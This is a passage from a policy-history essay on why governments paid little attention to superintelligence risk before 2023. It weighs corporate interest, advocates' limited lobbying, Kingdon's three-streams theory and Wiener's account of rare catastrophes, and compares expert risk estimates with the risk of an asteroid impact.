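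Critics later made the opposite charge, that companies gain from talk of superintelligence. The editors of Nature thought such talk attracted investment and weakened the case for regulation. The investor Marc Andreessen, whom Fisher and Severini quote, suspected that some chief executives wanted rules that would protect them from new competitors. Sam Altman's 2023 proposal for licences fits that suspicion. DeepMind's 2016 submission conflicts with the charge, because it didn't mention superintelligence, which the company could have used to look important or to ask for protection.

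Both charges may be true of different companies at different times, but neither explains why Congress, MPs and peers did so little before 2023. Proving either would require evidence of intent, such as the internal documents that exposed the tobacco companies. Profit alone also doesn't easily explain more recent behaviour. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the American government to support international work on ways to deliberately slow automated AI development. They said competition prevented any company from slowing down alone.

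### Advocates who did little lobbying

The people most worried about superintelligence mostly wrote for one another until the late 2010s. Perry and Uuk made this criticism from inside the field. They found that researchers had proposed many policies, from a complete moratorium on AGI to worldwide surveillance of secret projects, but had rarely asked how a legislature would pass one or what it would look like afterwards. A policy to monitor AGI projects, for instance, might acquire other purposes while a legislature debated it or after an agency took it over.

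Officials did hear evidence from advocates. Oxford and Cambridge researchers wrote to MPs, peers and the White House, and Bostrom spoke at a meeting in Parliament. Lobbying differs from giving evidence because it involves drafting amendments, finding sponsors, returning to the same office every month and knowing when a committee will vote. American charities can lose their tax status if they do too much of it. Some advocates also had a principled reason to hold back, since they thought regulation was premature and talk of powerful AI might start an arms race.

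Money for policy work arrived late. Musk's $10 million gift in 2015, which was large for the field at the time, paid for research. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $55 million to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University in Washington that advises on security and technology but does not campaign against superintelligence. In 2021 the cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin gave the Future of Life Institute tokens that it sold for more than $600 million.

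The European AI Act is the best case for this explanation. In 2021, the Future of Life Institute pointed out the Act's gap on general-purpose models, and it kept working on the issue. Risto Uuk, who had criticised his colleagues for neglecting policymaking two years earlier, joined the institute and worked on the Act in Brussels. The governments had nearly finished their text on such models when ChatGPT appeared. It is hard to say how much the institute contributed, because French officials had their own reasons to act.

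No lobby asked for Sherman's clause, which counts against this explanation. More lobbying in 2003 or 2009 would probably have achieved little, because advocates had not yet decided what governments should do. By 2016 they had, and a few people working full-time in Washington might have won funding for the safety research that the White House had praised. The explanation therefore best fits the years from about 2016 to 2020.

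### Kingdon's three streams

The American political scientist John Kingdon offered a way to combine several of these causes. He interviewed people in and around the federal government in the 1970s, and in 1984 he published a theory of why some subjects reach the agenda and others do not. He described three streams that mostly run separately:

- problems, which people notice through statistics, crises or complaints
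- policies, meaning proposals that specialists have worked out and discussed, often for years
- politics, such as the public mood, elections and pressure from organised groups

In Kingdon's theory, a subject gets serious attention when a recognized problem, an available proposal and favorable politics come together, during what he called a policy window. Windows are short, so someone has to be ready to push a proposal through, a role Kingdon called the policy entrepreneur. Perry and Uuk, who apply the theory to AI, add that a bad condition becomes a policy problem only if people find it intolerable and think the government can and should do something about it.

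Sherman was a good policy entrepreneur with an open policy window. The nanotechnology bill was certain to pass, and he attached his subject to it, but he had no worked-out proposal and few people saw a problem. His clause became law but had very little effect. In 2016 the White House had some proposals, thanks to Bostrom and others, but voters weren't pressing it to adopt them and an election was a month away. In 2023 many people could see a problem, campaigners had a list of measures, and ministers wanted to be seen to act.

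The theory also explains why different causes seem to matter at different times. Expert doubts and ridicule kept people from recognising a problem. Advocates did little policy work, so officials had few proposals, and the politics favoured action on harms that already had victims. Removing one obstacle did not help much while the others remained.

A weakness of Kingdon's theory is that it can fit almost any outcome afterwards, because one can usually find a missing stream in a case that failed. It is more useful when it rules something out. According to Kingdon, a change in the public mood should not produce a law without a workable proposal. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported in October 2026 that about eight in ten American adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.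 Congress has several proposals for doing this but has passed no binding federal law, so public mood and available proposals have not been enough. The missing part seems to be agreement among the people in power, since President Trump opposes robust regulation.

### Wiener's rare catastrophes

In *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* (2016), Jonathan Wiener, a law professor at Duke University, drew on psychology and law to argue that societies mismanage very rare catastrophes because they get no experience to learn from. He contrasted this with the tragedy of the commons, in which people who share something, such as a fishery, each take too much and ruin it. Those people can learn from experience and agree on limits.

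He named three causes. People judge how likely something is by how easily they can recall an example, so they neglect events that nobody remembers. They also become numb to large numbers, and may feel more for one victim than for a million. Finally, the law is a weak deterrent, because after a large enough disaster there may be no court left to punish anyone and nobody left to sue.

The last two causes fit the cases well. Elijah Cummings could tell a committee about police scanning faces at a protest in his own city, whereas European legislators cut the phrase "the survival of the species". The Dutch government resigned over its treatment of tens of thousands of families, but no minister expected to resign for neglecting the risk of extinction, because if it happened nobody would be left to demand a resignation.

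The first cause needs some adjustment, because people could easily picture a machine taking over. Films had given them an example, but an MP who thought of loss of control remembered the *Terminator*, knew it was fiction, and could dismiss the risk as fiction too. Asteroid films were less of a problem, because people could compare them with craters and a real impact on Jupiter.

Wiener also expected experts to worry more than the public about rare catastrophes, although the public usually worries more about familiar dangers such as nuclear waste. With AI, the public seems to have worried more at first. Many Americans were already worried about intelligent machines in 2015, while AAAI wrote in 2016 that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence. Officials mostly agreed with the experts they asked about the subject, so the low attention before 2023 was not simply a result of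 officials ignoring alarmed experts.

Experts have since moved closer to the public. In 2023, about 35% of researchers in Grace and colleagues' survey said slower progress would make them more optimistic about humanity's future, and 38% preferred faster progress. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of respondents favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. The two surveys may have reached different kinds of researchers, so the size of the shift is uncertain.

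### Whether low attention was right at the time

The low attention may have been a reasonable judgment, although most of these explanations imply it was a mistake. In 2016, the median forecast date was at least 24 years away, officials had no dangerous system to examine, and advocates were asking them not to regulate. Officials also had limited staff and had to deal with other issues, such as bail hearings and biased software. Research cited by Perry and Uuk found that laws written in anticipation of a technology tend to age badly, so a 2016 law on superintelligence would probably have described the wrong kind of machine.

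Some serious writers still think superintelligence is the wrong basis for policy. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a "normal technology", like electricity or the internet, whose effects depend on how quickly people and institutions adapt to it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they stress that normal does not mean mundane or predictable, so their position is milder than the one the Lords took in 2018. If they are right, officials who concentrated on existing uses were broadly right too, though they may have underestimated how large those uses would become.

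The experts' own numbers make the strongest case that officials should have done more. In 2013 the most-cited AI authors gave a 10% chance of human-level machines by 2024, and an 8% chance that such machines would eventually prove catastrophic. Multiplying the two gives the chance that the machines would arrive by 2024 and end in disaster:

0.10 × 0.08 = 0.008

That is slightly under 1%. The calculation is rough because it mixes a median with an average and treats the two answers as independent. It also relies on answers from only 29 people.

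For comparison, an asteroid a kilometre wide hits Earth about once in 500,000 years, so the chance of an impact between 2016 and 2024 was about 1 in 60,000. NASA spent around $50 million in 2016 on finding and tracking near-Earth objects. An official could have believed that the researchers overstated the danger of AI by a factor of 500 and still have put it at about the same level as the asteroid risk.

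There is good reason to discount the researchers' figure heavily, because it rested on opinion, while the asteroid estimate rests on evidence from craters and orbits. Congress also knew that paying for a better telescope would help find more asteroids, whereas in 2016 nobody could promise that $50 million would make a future machine easier to control. Officials could still have paid for a few years of research to find out whether such work was possible, and assigned someone to read the results.
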